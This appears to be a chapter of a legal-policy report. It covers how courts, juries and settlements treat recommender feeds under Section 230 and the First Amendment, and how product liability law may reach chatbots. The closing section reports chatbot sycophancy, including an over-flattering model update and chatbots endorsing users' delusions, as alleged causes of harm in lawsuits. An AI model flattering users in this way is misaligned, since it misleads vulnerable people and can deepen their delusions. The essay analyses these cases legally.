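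The Supreme Court decided two similar cases in May 2023. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, about a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, the justices unanimously held that the platforms had not aided and abetted Islamic State. They noted that the recommendation algorithms treated the group's videos like any others and matched them with people likely to watch. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks blamed YouTube's recommendations. The court sent that case back without interpreting Section 230, because the family's claim seemed likely to fail under *Taamneh* anyway. The algorithms' neutrality was a good defence against the claim that the platforms knowingly helped terrorists, but it would be a weaker defence against a negligence claim, which doesn't require any intention to help.

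### Moody v. NetChoice and its footnote

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts. To guide those courts, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them. Her main examples were Facebook's and YouTube's feeds, which apply the companies' published standards.

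In footnote 5, Kagan said that the court was not dealing with feeds that "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want, without regard to any independent standard for content. Many recommender systems trained on user signals could fall into this category, and the court left open whether the First Amendment protects them.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained the difficulty in a separate opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes. If people decide to remove posts that promote a political candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their decision, even if the software does most of the deleting. Barrett was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like, because there may be no person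 who formed the view that the feed supposedly expresses.

The privacy group EPIC reads *Moody* narrowly, as protecting a company's curation under its own guidelines (*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*). The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) takes the broader view that platforms have the same power over their curated feeds as newspapers have over their pages, but treats Barrett's question as a possible exception.

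### Anderson v. TikTok

Eight weeks after *Moody*, the Third Circuit appeals court used that decision against a platform in *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc* (2024). Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, had died attempting a dangerous "challenge" she had seen in a TikTok video. According to her mother's complaint, TikTok's algorithm had put the video on Nylah's For You Page, a personalised feed that users don't have to search.

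The judges reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230. The statute covers only information from someone else, so it did not protect TikTok's recommendation. They limited this reasoning to videos that TikTok promoted and users had not specifically requested. If Nylah had found the video by searching, they wrote, TikTok might have been more like a repository of other people's material.

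The complaint said that TikTok's algorithm used age and other personal details as well as users' behaviour, and TikTok conceded that the algorithm, as described, did not respond solely to behaviour. That concession brought TikTok within Kagan's account of expressive feeds, which the judges then used to deny TikTok protection under Section 230.

This reasoning has a gap, because people can express themselves by selecting other people's words without becoming the source of those words. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter exercises its own rights and also publishes information that someone else provided. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* warns that the Third Circuit turned a victory for platforms' speech into a new source of liability. If a platform loses its immunity by applying editorial standards, it is in much the same position as Prodigy was before Congress passed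 Section 230.

*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) accepts the court's result but not its reasoning. McBrien argues that Section 230 didn't bar the claims because they alleged that TikTok's own design had caused the death. Judge Paul Matey, writing separately in *Anderson*, reached much the same result from the history of the statute. In his view, Section 230 protects a company for hosting a video but not for recommending one it knows could be harmful. The complaint alleged that TikTok knew the challenge was spreading, that its algorithm was showing it to children, and that several had died. Matey's approach would make a company's knowledge important, so it would be less useful against a trait that nobody expected.

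TikTok abandoned its appeal to the Supreme Court, as Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* notes. The decision therefore remained binding on federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

### The courts that disagreed

In the Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), the daughter of a man whom Dylann Roof murdered at a Charleston church in 2015 argued that Facebook had helped radicalise Roof. Judge Barbara Keenan held that Section 230 barred the daughter's state-law claims because they "attack the manner in which Facebook's algorithm sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim's Child* (2025) reported. Keenan compared ranking to an editor's choice of stories for the front page.

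Judge Allison Jones Rushing, dissenting in part, considered a suggestion to join a group to be Facebook's own speech, as quoted in MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*. The majority replied that the complaint didn't allege that Roof had joined a hate group because of such a suggestion. Meta pointed out in a later brief (2025) that the court had also found the complaint inadequate under South Carolina law, so the daughter might have lost even without Section 230. The Supreme Court refused to hear her appeal in October 2025, which ended the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025).

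*Patterson* arose from the 2022 shooting in which a white supremacist killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket. Survivors and relatives sued several platforms, alleging that their design had addicted the gunman and that their algorithms had fed him racist material. In July 2025 the Appellate Division dismissed the claims 3–2. The majority followed *Force* and *M.P.* in holding that Section 230 protected the ranking. It rejected *Anderson*, reasoning that platforms would be liable for every defamatory post they recommended if recommending a post made it their own speech.

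New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal on 23 November 2026 by four votes to three, but mostly for a different reason. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the short, unsigned majority opinion dismissed the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit because the gunman's crime was too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of the companies' platform designs. The court upheld the dismissal under Section 230 for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan because the complaints never specified what made those services addictive.

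The companies won, but the higher court did not endorse the Appellate Division's broad reading of Section 230. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the remaining companies designed addictive products. She also doubted that the court's older test of whether a service was performing a publisher's traditional editorial functions helps much in classifying what modern platforms do. The majority limited its ruling to cases like this one, in which the alleged addiction harmed the user and the user then harmed others. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reported that lawyers for one victim's family were considering their options.

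### The defence that the feed only follows its users

A platform's lawyers can describe the same feed in two ways. If they say it gives people whatever they seem to want, the company looks like a neutral carrier of other people's posts. This helps its Section 230 defence, but the feed then sounds like the kind whose First Amendment protection Kagan left undecided in footnote 5. If they say the company chooses posts according to its own values, they strengthen its First Amendment defence, but under *Anderson* it could lose its Section 230 immunity.

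X runs this risk when it says its 2026 feed has no hand-engineered features, because the less human judgement it claims to use, the harder it is to explain what the feed expresses.

The *Patterson* majority in the Appellate Division thought platforms were protected however ranking is classified, and called their position "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". If ranking is publishing other people's content, Section 230 applies, and if it is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment does. The majority thought the companies had both protections.

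A platform can consistently claim both protections, because an editor can publish other people's work and express a view by selecting it. But the majority's conclusion goes too far, because the First Amendment doesn't protect speakers from every lawsuit, and a claim that isn't about speech may fall outside both protections. Judge Henry Nowak pointed out in dissent that product warnings and a surgeon's explanation of an operation are also speech, yet people can sue when someone fails to give them.

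The majority also had to explain why footnote 5 didn't apply, and it used the plaintiffs' main accusation to support the platforms' defence. The plaintiffs had said the platforms chose material to maximise the gunman's engagement, so, the majority reasoned, they had not alleged feeds that followed "solely" what he did.

A small example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of getting a like and a 1% chance of getting a comment, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. With Facebook's 2018 weights of 1 for a like and 30 for a significant comment, and assuming that all these comments are significant, the scores are:

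$$A = 0.10 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 30 = 0.40$$

$$B = 0.04 \times 1 + 0.03 \times 30 = 0.94$$

If the company cuts the weight of a comment to 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A comes first. Only the company's choice has changed. In this sense no feed responds solely to its users, because someone has to decide which of their actions count and by how much. But if any such decision made a feed expressive, footnote 5 would apply to no feed. It makes more sense to ask whether the company's choice reflects a view about what posts should contain. A rule against hate speech reflects such a view, but a weight on comments doesn't obviously do so.

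Most large platforms have both, so judges must decide whether to assess the whole feed or only the part the plaintiff complains about. Some trial judges have used the exception. One cited footnote 5 in refusing to dismiss the District of Columbia's case against Meta, and a New York judge did the same in that state's case against TikTok.

### Suing over the design

Many plaintiffs now try to avoid the question by arguing that a platform is a product with features that would be unsafe whatever people posted. Their leading precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged young people to drive recklessly. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't apply, because Snap had built the filter and the danger came from the driving, not from any message.

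In thousands of cases against social media companies, lawyers have extended this argument to autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a feed never ends. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, accepted it in 2023 when deciding whether the complaints could proceed, which required her to assume that the allegations were true. She wrote that the features allegedly harm minors "regardless of the particular third-party content", according to MediaPost's *Teens Can Sue Platforms Over Social Media Addiction, Judge Rules*.

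Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snap asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants when there is no real factual dispute for a jury to resolve. By the time the judge ruled in November 2025, she had evidence to consider (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). The plaintiff, a young woman known as K.G.M., had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. An expert witness had concluded that such features could cause the kinds of harm K.G.M. described.

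Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to other people's posts. Kuhl answered that a feature that pushes someone to keep watching harmful material can still be a cause of harm in its own right. It wasn't enough for Meta to show that K.G.M. would not have been injured without the posts. Kuhl also rejected the First Amendment defence, because infinite scroll affects how people use a platform whatever it shows them, which makes it unlike an editor's choice of what to include. She left the jury to decide whether the features or the posts had injured K.G.M.

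K.G.M. also claimed that the companies should have warned people. A company could give such a warning without changing any posts. K.G.M.'s mother, who learned of the dangers from a television programme, testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier.

Kuhl denied all four companies' motions in K.G.M.'s case. She sent three cases to trial as tests for the rest (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025) and cut a negligence allegation from one of them (Claims Journal, *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims*, 2025). The companies could still argue immunity and free speech to jurors (Daily Journal, *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits*, 2025). After a jury found Meta and Google liable to K.G.M., Kuhl rejected the Section 230 argument again in June 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Google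 and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026).

But Kuhl's November ruling did not decide whether ranking is the platform's own act. Meta had asked her to declare that Section 230 or the First Amendment barred any claim of harm from recommended content. She refused on procedural grounds, because California judges can't use summary judgment to remove only part of a negligence claim.

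### Whether ranking can be separated from the posts

Defenders of the platforms object that a feed has no effect apart from its content. The *Patterson* majority wrote that the plaintiffs could not plausibly claim the gunman would have murdered anyone if he had become addicted to cookery lessons or cat videos. It also argued that a platform can hardly display so much material without ranking it, and that any ranking involves a judgement about what people may want to see first. TechFreedom (2026), an advocacy group, similarly argued in a brief to the Court of Appeals that the people who run a service use algorithms to carry out their editorial judgements.

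The cat videos are a good test, but they don't always favour the platform. A girl who watches cat videos until three in the morning loses as much sleep as one who watches anything else, and K.G.M. testified that TikTok's endless scrolling had interfered with her sleep. The Buffalo plaintiffs had a harder case, because the racism of the posts was central to their account of why the gunman killed. Claims about girls' body image fall in between, because both the hours of viewing and the pictures could contribute.

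Another test, suggested by Nowak's dissent, is whether the company could have fixed the problem without reviewing, editing or removing anyone's posts. It could have stopped sending notifications at night, reminded users how long they had been on the app, or given parents better controls. He admitted that infinite scroll and autoplay involve other people's posts "at least tangentially", but argued that Section 230 did not protect those features either.

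This test works less well for a training objective. Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero without anyone having to read or remove a post, but the change was bound to affect which posts people saw. A plaintiff could fairly argue that Facebook chose the original weight before anyone had written the posts that benefited from it, though Facebook could just as fairly reply that deciding what goes at the top is part of an editor's job.

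The Knight Institute (2026), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, proposed a compromise in its brief in *Patterson*, under which Section 230 would cover choices that can't be separated from publishing but leave companies open to claims over harmful design or engineering. That division is sensible for notifications and ranking by topic, but engagement weights are both engineering and a way of choosing what to publish. At least one judge has been willing to treat such an algorithm as design. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reported a tentative ruling that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from California's claim that its algorithms keep young people scrolling for profit.

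## What juries and settlements have required of recommender companies

In March 2026, two American juries found against Meta on consecutive days over harm to young people. Meta and its rivals have since settled most of the cases that were about to go before another jury. The verdicts and settlements have cost Meta a lot of money and will limit how long many teenagers can use its apps, but they have barely changed what its feeds are trained to maximise.

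### Two verdicts in one week

K.G.M., whose case Judge Kuhl had sent to trial, was 20 when a Los Angeles jury decided it. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google-owned YouTube as defendants. Her lawyers argued that both companies had designed their products negligently and failed to warn users of the risks. They blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, and compared the apps to a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

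On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent and awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube. Daily Journal reported that the jurors split 10–2 on negligence, one vote more than is required for a civil verdict in California. They also found the companies acted with malice, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Kuhl refused to order a new trial in early June. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that both companies appealed in July.

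Meta's share was $4.2 million, a little over half an hour of profit at its recent rate of about $16 billion a quarter. The verdict matters more as a guide to what other cases might be worth. California's courts have grouped together more than 3,000 of them. If every plaintiff won $6 million, which is unlikely, the total would be over $18 billion.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm to young people and limited under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month, according to PPC Land (2026). In October another New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in a separate case about Facebook users' privacy and the company's handling of hate speech.

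### Proving what one feature did

A plaintiff who proves that a product was badly designed must also prove that the design hurt her. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s mental health problems were separate from her social media use, according to Newser's *Meta, YouTube Found Negligent in 'Bellwether' Trial*. YouTube cited data showing that she had spent about a minute a day on Shorts, its endlessly scrolling feed of short videos, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). That defence was weaker than it sounds because the figure left out all the ordinary videos that autoplay could have served her as a child. She testified that she had started using YouTube at six, and Shorts launched in 2020, when she was about 14.

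The law professor Gregory Dickinson thinks that causation is nevertheless one of the companies' better defences, because it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature harmed her. He was speaking to Bansal (2026), for *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*

A company's own experiments only partly solve the problem, because they measure a feature's average effect, not its effect on a particular user. Suppose a company turns off autoplay for a random half of its users, and their average use falls from 100 minutes a day to 95. Autoplay adds five minutes on average, but the result would be the same whether everyone watched five minutes less or one person in twelve watched an hour less and nobody else changed. In the second case, a plaintiff would have to show that she was among the one in twelve, and that the extra hour, rather than something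 else in her life, made her ill.

The effect of the ranking is even harder to isolate than that of autoplay. Researchers in the Twitter audit could compare two feeds because they had collected both at the time. A teenager who sues years later has, at best, a record of the feed she saw, and nobody knows what a feed with a different training objective would have shown her.

The jury in K.G.M.'s case had to decide whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, which it could be even if other things contributed. Her lawyers therefore did not have to separate the features completely. This made it possible for her to win, but a verdict about several features together gives engineers little idea which one to change.

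States can avoid much of this difficulty by suing under consumer protection law. New Mexico's penalties depended on the number of violations, not on how badly any particular child was hurt. The states that took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, in August similarly sued over the company's design, business practices and public statements. California's lawyer told the jury that Meta set out to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm, according to Fortune (2026).

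### What the internal documents added

To prove that Meta hid something, the states had to show what the company knew. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that internal studies had found young users having harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted in public. The states also questioned Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly even though very few teenagers used it, as Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported.

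A 2023 slide about responding to regulation read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The Instagram design director who co-wrote the presentation said he didn't remember writing that slide, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). The slide would make a bad impression on any jury, but it doesn't show that Meta knew of a particular harm. The evidence about "Take a Break" is probably more important because it sets a public claim against a measured result.

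Engagement records can also be evidence. In February the judge overseeing the exchange of evidence ordered Meta to supply new figures for time spent on Instagram and Facebook, after the states argued that the company had skewed its earlier figures downwards (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL*). A company that trains its recommender on time spent will find it hard to claim that it didn't know how long people used its product.

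Settling stops this evidence from coming out in court. Mosseri was due back on the witness stand the morning Meta and the states presented their agreement. When Snap settled with two teenagers in November, the child safety campaigner Sarah Gardner said the company had wanted to keep thousands of damaging documents from the public. Gardner is a long-standing critic of Snap, and the settlement makes her claim hard for the public to check.

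### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta settled in the second week of the Oakland trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on 26 August, the day she received it, making the settlement enforceable as a court order. That morning she had asked how the limits would work for teenagers whose parents couldn't or wouldn't supervise them, but said she would not prolong such a complicated case "for a tweak". The California Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), described the agreement as still subject to court approval, and some commentators still believed this the next day.

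Meta guaranteed the 51 participating states and territories, including the District of Columbia, about $11.7 billion over ten years. They get about $5 billion more only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube become bound by similar limits and, broadly, the richest of them owe comparable sums. Smaller payments for legal costs and an older privacy dispute bring the total to between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains that reports of $18 billion include a separate agreement with Texas. The guaranteed instalments are less than 2% of Meta's recent annual profit.

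The main limits apply by default to users aged 13 to 17, and tighten if the three rivals follow:

| | At first | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook | One hour on each app, two hours in total |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |

A parent can lift these limits. Neither messaging nor videos of at least 22 minutes count towards the two hours. Meta must also mute notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, interrupt long sessions, and stop teenagers using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It has until late February 2027 to make most of these changes, so nobody can yet say how well they work.

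An independent auditor will check whether Meta does what it promised. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and communications, unless they are legally privileged, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to fix it. But in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, points out that the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents would be unable to judge the data. The public will get only an executive summary of each report, with confidential material removed.

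Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Individuals and schools can't sue to enforce the agreement, though they keep any claims of their own, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

### What the feed still maximises

The settlement's two-hour limit reduces a teenager's exposure to Instagram's feed without changing how Instagram ranks posts. If Instagram puts a post that will hold her attention for four minutes above one she would rather see, because time spent weighs heavily in its ranking, she could still see the two posts in that order until her two hours ran out. The limit also treats all use alike, although Kleinberg and colleagues showed that two visits of the same length can be worth very different amounts to the people making them. Because long videos are exempt, Meta has a reason to steer teenagers towards them.

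Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said the day after the settlement that its product changes are significant but don't disrupt personalisation, the main driver of Meta's business (Hendrix, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, 2026).

She is largely right, though two of the terms affect the feed. By late December 2026, Meta must let teenagers choose a non-personalised home feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow in chronological order instead of ranking them by predicted engagement. Meta must offer this choice regularly and can't preselect either option. But the Twitter audit found that users slightly preferred engagement-ranked posts overall, so many teenagers may decline.

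The other term requires Meta to keep interrupting repeated exposure to subjects that can be harmful in large amounts, such as weight loss and muscular physiques. This limits what the feed can show someone in succession, even when the system has learned that they linger on such posts. However, Meta says it already had these measures, and it can continue training the underlying model to predict engagement.

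The Stanford researcher Jennifer King pointed out that infinite scroll, which K.G.M.'s lawyers had blamed, is not covered at all. Meta doesn't have to turn autoplay off for teenagers, though they can do so themselves.

Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, objects that the settlement imposes no duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming users. The omission matters for traits that nobody chose. Meta could hide every like and block every cosmetic filter on the list, then add a weight that made its feed more compulsive in a way the states hadn't thought to forbid. A duty of care would cover that weight too, although a court would have to decide what was reasonable.

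Lawrence also complained, after about an hour with the documents, that he could see no monitoring of internal data. That overstates the problem, since the auditor has access to raw data and Meta must regularly measure how often teenagers have harmful experiences. But the auditor's job is to check compliance with the settlement's terms. Since no term sets the ranking weights, Meta could argue that most information about those weights is irrelevant to the audit.

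### Age checks and speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has almost the opposite complaint, that the settlement controls users too much. Meta can't treat teenagers differently without knowing which users are teenagers, so it must assess the age of everyone who uses Instagram or Facebook in the participating states. EFF (2026) argues that this threatens adults' privacy and anonymity as well as teenagers'. A new user whose age hasn't been assessed after 14 days gets a teenager's account, whatever age they say they are.

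The accuracy rules also encourage Meta to err towards classifying users as teenagers. If it uses a commercial method, it may wrongly classify as adults no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. EFF notes that no such limit applies to adults classified as teenagers. Meta can therefore meet its targets by treating everyone whose age is in doubt as a teenager, leaving the adults among them to appeal.

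EFF worries about how the rules on what teenagers may see will affect speech. These rules mostly repeat Meta's existing policies, but the states can now enforce them. EFF says Meta has used its restricted goods policy to remove information about abortion medication, and has applied its nudity policy inconsistently to posts about breast cancer. An attorney general who wanted less of this material could threaten to enforce the settlement, and Meta would have given up the First Amendment defences it might otherwise have used. Meta might resist, but it would have little commercial reason to, because these posts make it hardly any money.

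Teenagers who want looser limits also lose privacy at home, because a supervising parent can see whom they follow and who messages them. This could endanger teenagers whose parents are hostile or abusive. EFF would prefer Meta to offer time limits and chronological feeds to people of any age.

EFF and Jain want different things, but changing the training objective could address part of both complaints. Meta could give time spent less weight for all its users without knowing anyone's age. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) similarly argues that more must be done about the data practices behind the harm. But a government that ordered a new ranking formula would face the First Amendment arguments the Supreme Court left open in *Moody*.

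Settlements offer a way around that problem. The Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom thinks some of Meta's changes would have been hard to achieve through legislation, and counts this among the benefits of settling. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, warns that officials can use private deals to get results that would be unconstitutional if a law required them. Meta can give up its own right to arrange a feed, but the teenagers whose reading and posting the settlement restricts took no part in the negotiations.

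### TikTok's deal and the cases that never reached a verdict

TikTok settled with Alabama in September, agreeing to pay $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Keller found its product commitments weak compared with Meta's, even though some of the wording was identical. She also knows of no precedent for Meta's offer to pay states extra if its competitors accept similar rules. In both deals, a state's income depends partly on what happens outside its own case. Alabama has a financial reason to hope that other states accept TikTok's offer, whether or not the terms protect children well.

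Most of the private test cases have ended without a verdict as well:

- **May:** Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled with a Kentucky school district, the first chosen for a federal trial.
- **July:** TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with a teenager from Florida, who then dropped her case against Meta.
- **October and November:** two more teenagers, who had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, settled with Meta around the start of their trial and with Snap on 2 November.

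The terms of the last group are confidential, so the public doesn't know whether any company promised those teenagers a change to its feed.

Courts choose bellwether cases to estimate what thousands of similar ones are worth. The law professor Eric Goldman compares this to statistical sampling, which fails if the parties can withdraw from the sample. Dickinson adds that each settlement leaves both sides with less information for valuing the remaining claims. He thinks companies are settling even cases they might win, because causation is a subtle argument to make to a jury that may dislike them.

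A settlement also sets no precedent, since no court has ruled on whether the company broke the law. Meta's agreement says that it creates no standard of care in states that did not join, and another company could argue in the next case that the law never required any of what Meta agreed to do. Jury verdicts don't bind other courts either. The appeals in K.G.M.'s case could produce a binding ruling, at least in California, unless the parties settle first. The next federal test trial is due in early 2027.

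## Product liability for chatbots and other learned behaviour

A social network can argue that other people wrote the posts it ranks, but a chatbot company would find that argument much harder to make because its own model writes the replies. People who say a chatbot harmed them or their relatives have mostly sued under product liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries from defective products. Courts developed these rules for goods such as cars and power tools, and have only begun to decide how to apply them to a trait that a model learned from its users.

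### What a plaintiff must prove

In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, mainly allege design defect, failure to warn and negligence. Later plaintiffs have largely copied these claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds negligent undertaking, which means taking on a protective task and doing it carelessly.

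A design defect claim is usually one of strict liability, so the plaintiff has to prove that the product was unsafe and injured her, but not that the company was careless. Many states also require her to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are, she can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design injured her, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how likely and serious the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost.

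Ordinary consumers probably don't expect a chatbot to endorse a delusion, though OpenAI could reply that most people know chatbots are agreeable. Weighing a design's risks against its benefits suits a training objective better than asking what consumers expect, because it lets a jury compare one reward weighting with another.

A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must show that the company knew or could have known of a risk that ordinary users would not recognise, and that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. Published research had made sycophancy a known risk by 2023. It is harder to show that a warning would have worked. Cheng and colleagues' participants thought a flattering chatbot was about as objective as a critical one, and someone who is losing touch with reality may trust the chatbot more than the warning. A warning might be more useful to parents and partners, who could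 act on it.

Negligence concerns the company's conduct. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose that testing an update for sycophancy, including a week's delay, costs $2 million. One update in five is dangerously flattering, and the test catches half of those. Each dangerous update that is released seriously injures 50 people, at a cost of $1 million per person. The test then prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 × $1 million, or $5 million, so skipping it is negligent. If a dangerous update injures only five people, the test prevents an expected loss of $500,000, and the company can reasonably skip it.

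Nobody has published the real injury rate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, 500 million users would include 350,000 such people. If flattery seriously injured only one in 7,000 of them, it would cause the 50 injuries in the example.

### Reward weights as alternative designs

Meta's comparison of chatbots trained with different weights on heart reactions shows what an alternative design for a learned trait could look like. Someone injured by a chatbot trained this way could use results like these to show that a lower weight was feasible, and the company could use them to show what users would have lost.

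A plaintiff suing over OpenAI's April 2025 update could argue that the other candidates the company had tested were alternative designs. Failing to run a sycophancy test belongs in a negligence claim, because the test leaves the model unchanged and so is not an alternative design, but any version that would have passed the test is one.

The plaintiff must also show that the alternative would have made a difference to her. In the earlier illustration of how three training changes could combine, the flattering reply appeared about 68% of the time with all three, 38% with any one removed, and 5% with none. If a single flattering reply caused an injury, the chance that removing one change would have prevented it is roughly:

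$$\frac{0.68 - 0.38}{0.68} \approx 44\%$$

With all three changes removed, the chance is about 93%. Civil plaintiffs usually have to prove that their claim is more likely true than not, so a plaintiff who blamed only the thumbs ratings could lose while one who blamed the whole update could win. But this calculation is hard to apply to a delusion that builds over hundreds of replies, and a jury may need to find only that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

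Each update can also count as a new design, because American courts generally judge a product as it was when the company distributed it. "GPT-4o" referred to a series of models. In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the state of Florida lists Adam Raine among the people who used the model that OpenAI later admitted was "overly supportive but disingenuous". But that admission was about the April update, which began to reach users 13 days after Adam died. His parents need evidence about earlier versions, so Altman's remark that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic would be more useful to them.

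The case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, is almost the opposite. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months before. But by August it had also published two reports on sycophancy, so it would have difficulty arguing that it didn't know about the risk.

In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety improvement made after her injury to prove that the earlier product was defective, though she can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies this. California's state courts are more permissive in strict liability cases, so the Raines, who sued there, may be able to present the rollback as evidence of a defect.

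### What the judge decided in Garcia

The most cited American ruling on chatbots is Judge Anne Conway's order in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. He became deeply attached to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

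Lawyers disagree about whether Conway held the chatbot to be a product. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* suggests a broad ruling. Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's side, says the core issue is whether the language model itself is defective. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the order as extending the social media cases, in which courts look at a product's functions and design. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reads the order more narrowly, as covering only defects in the app's design.

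Conway held that Character.AI is a product only where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Earlier courts had refused to treat the content of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products, but a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as one when a man said it had distracted the driver who hit him. Conway followed the same distinction, classing the failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms as design choices. She classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, but reasoned that they had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

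Conway did not say whether a learned trait such as flattery counts as design or content. Flattery looks like content because it appears only in a chatbot's words, but so do some of the mannerisms she listed as design features, such as a character that stutters or types "Uhm". This suggests that a tendency running through thousands of conversations can be part of the design, even if a particular sentence is not. A defendant could object that violence runs throughout some video games and courts have still called it expression.

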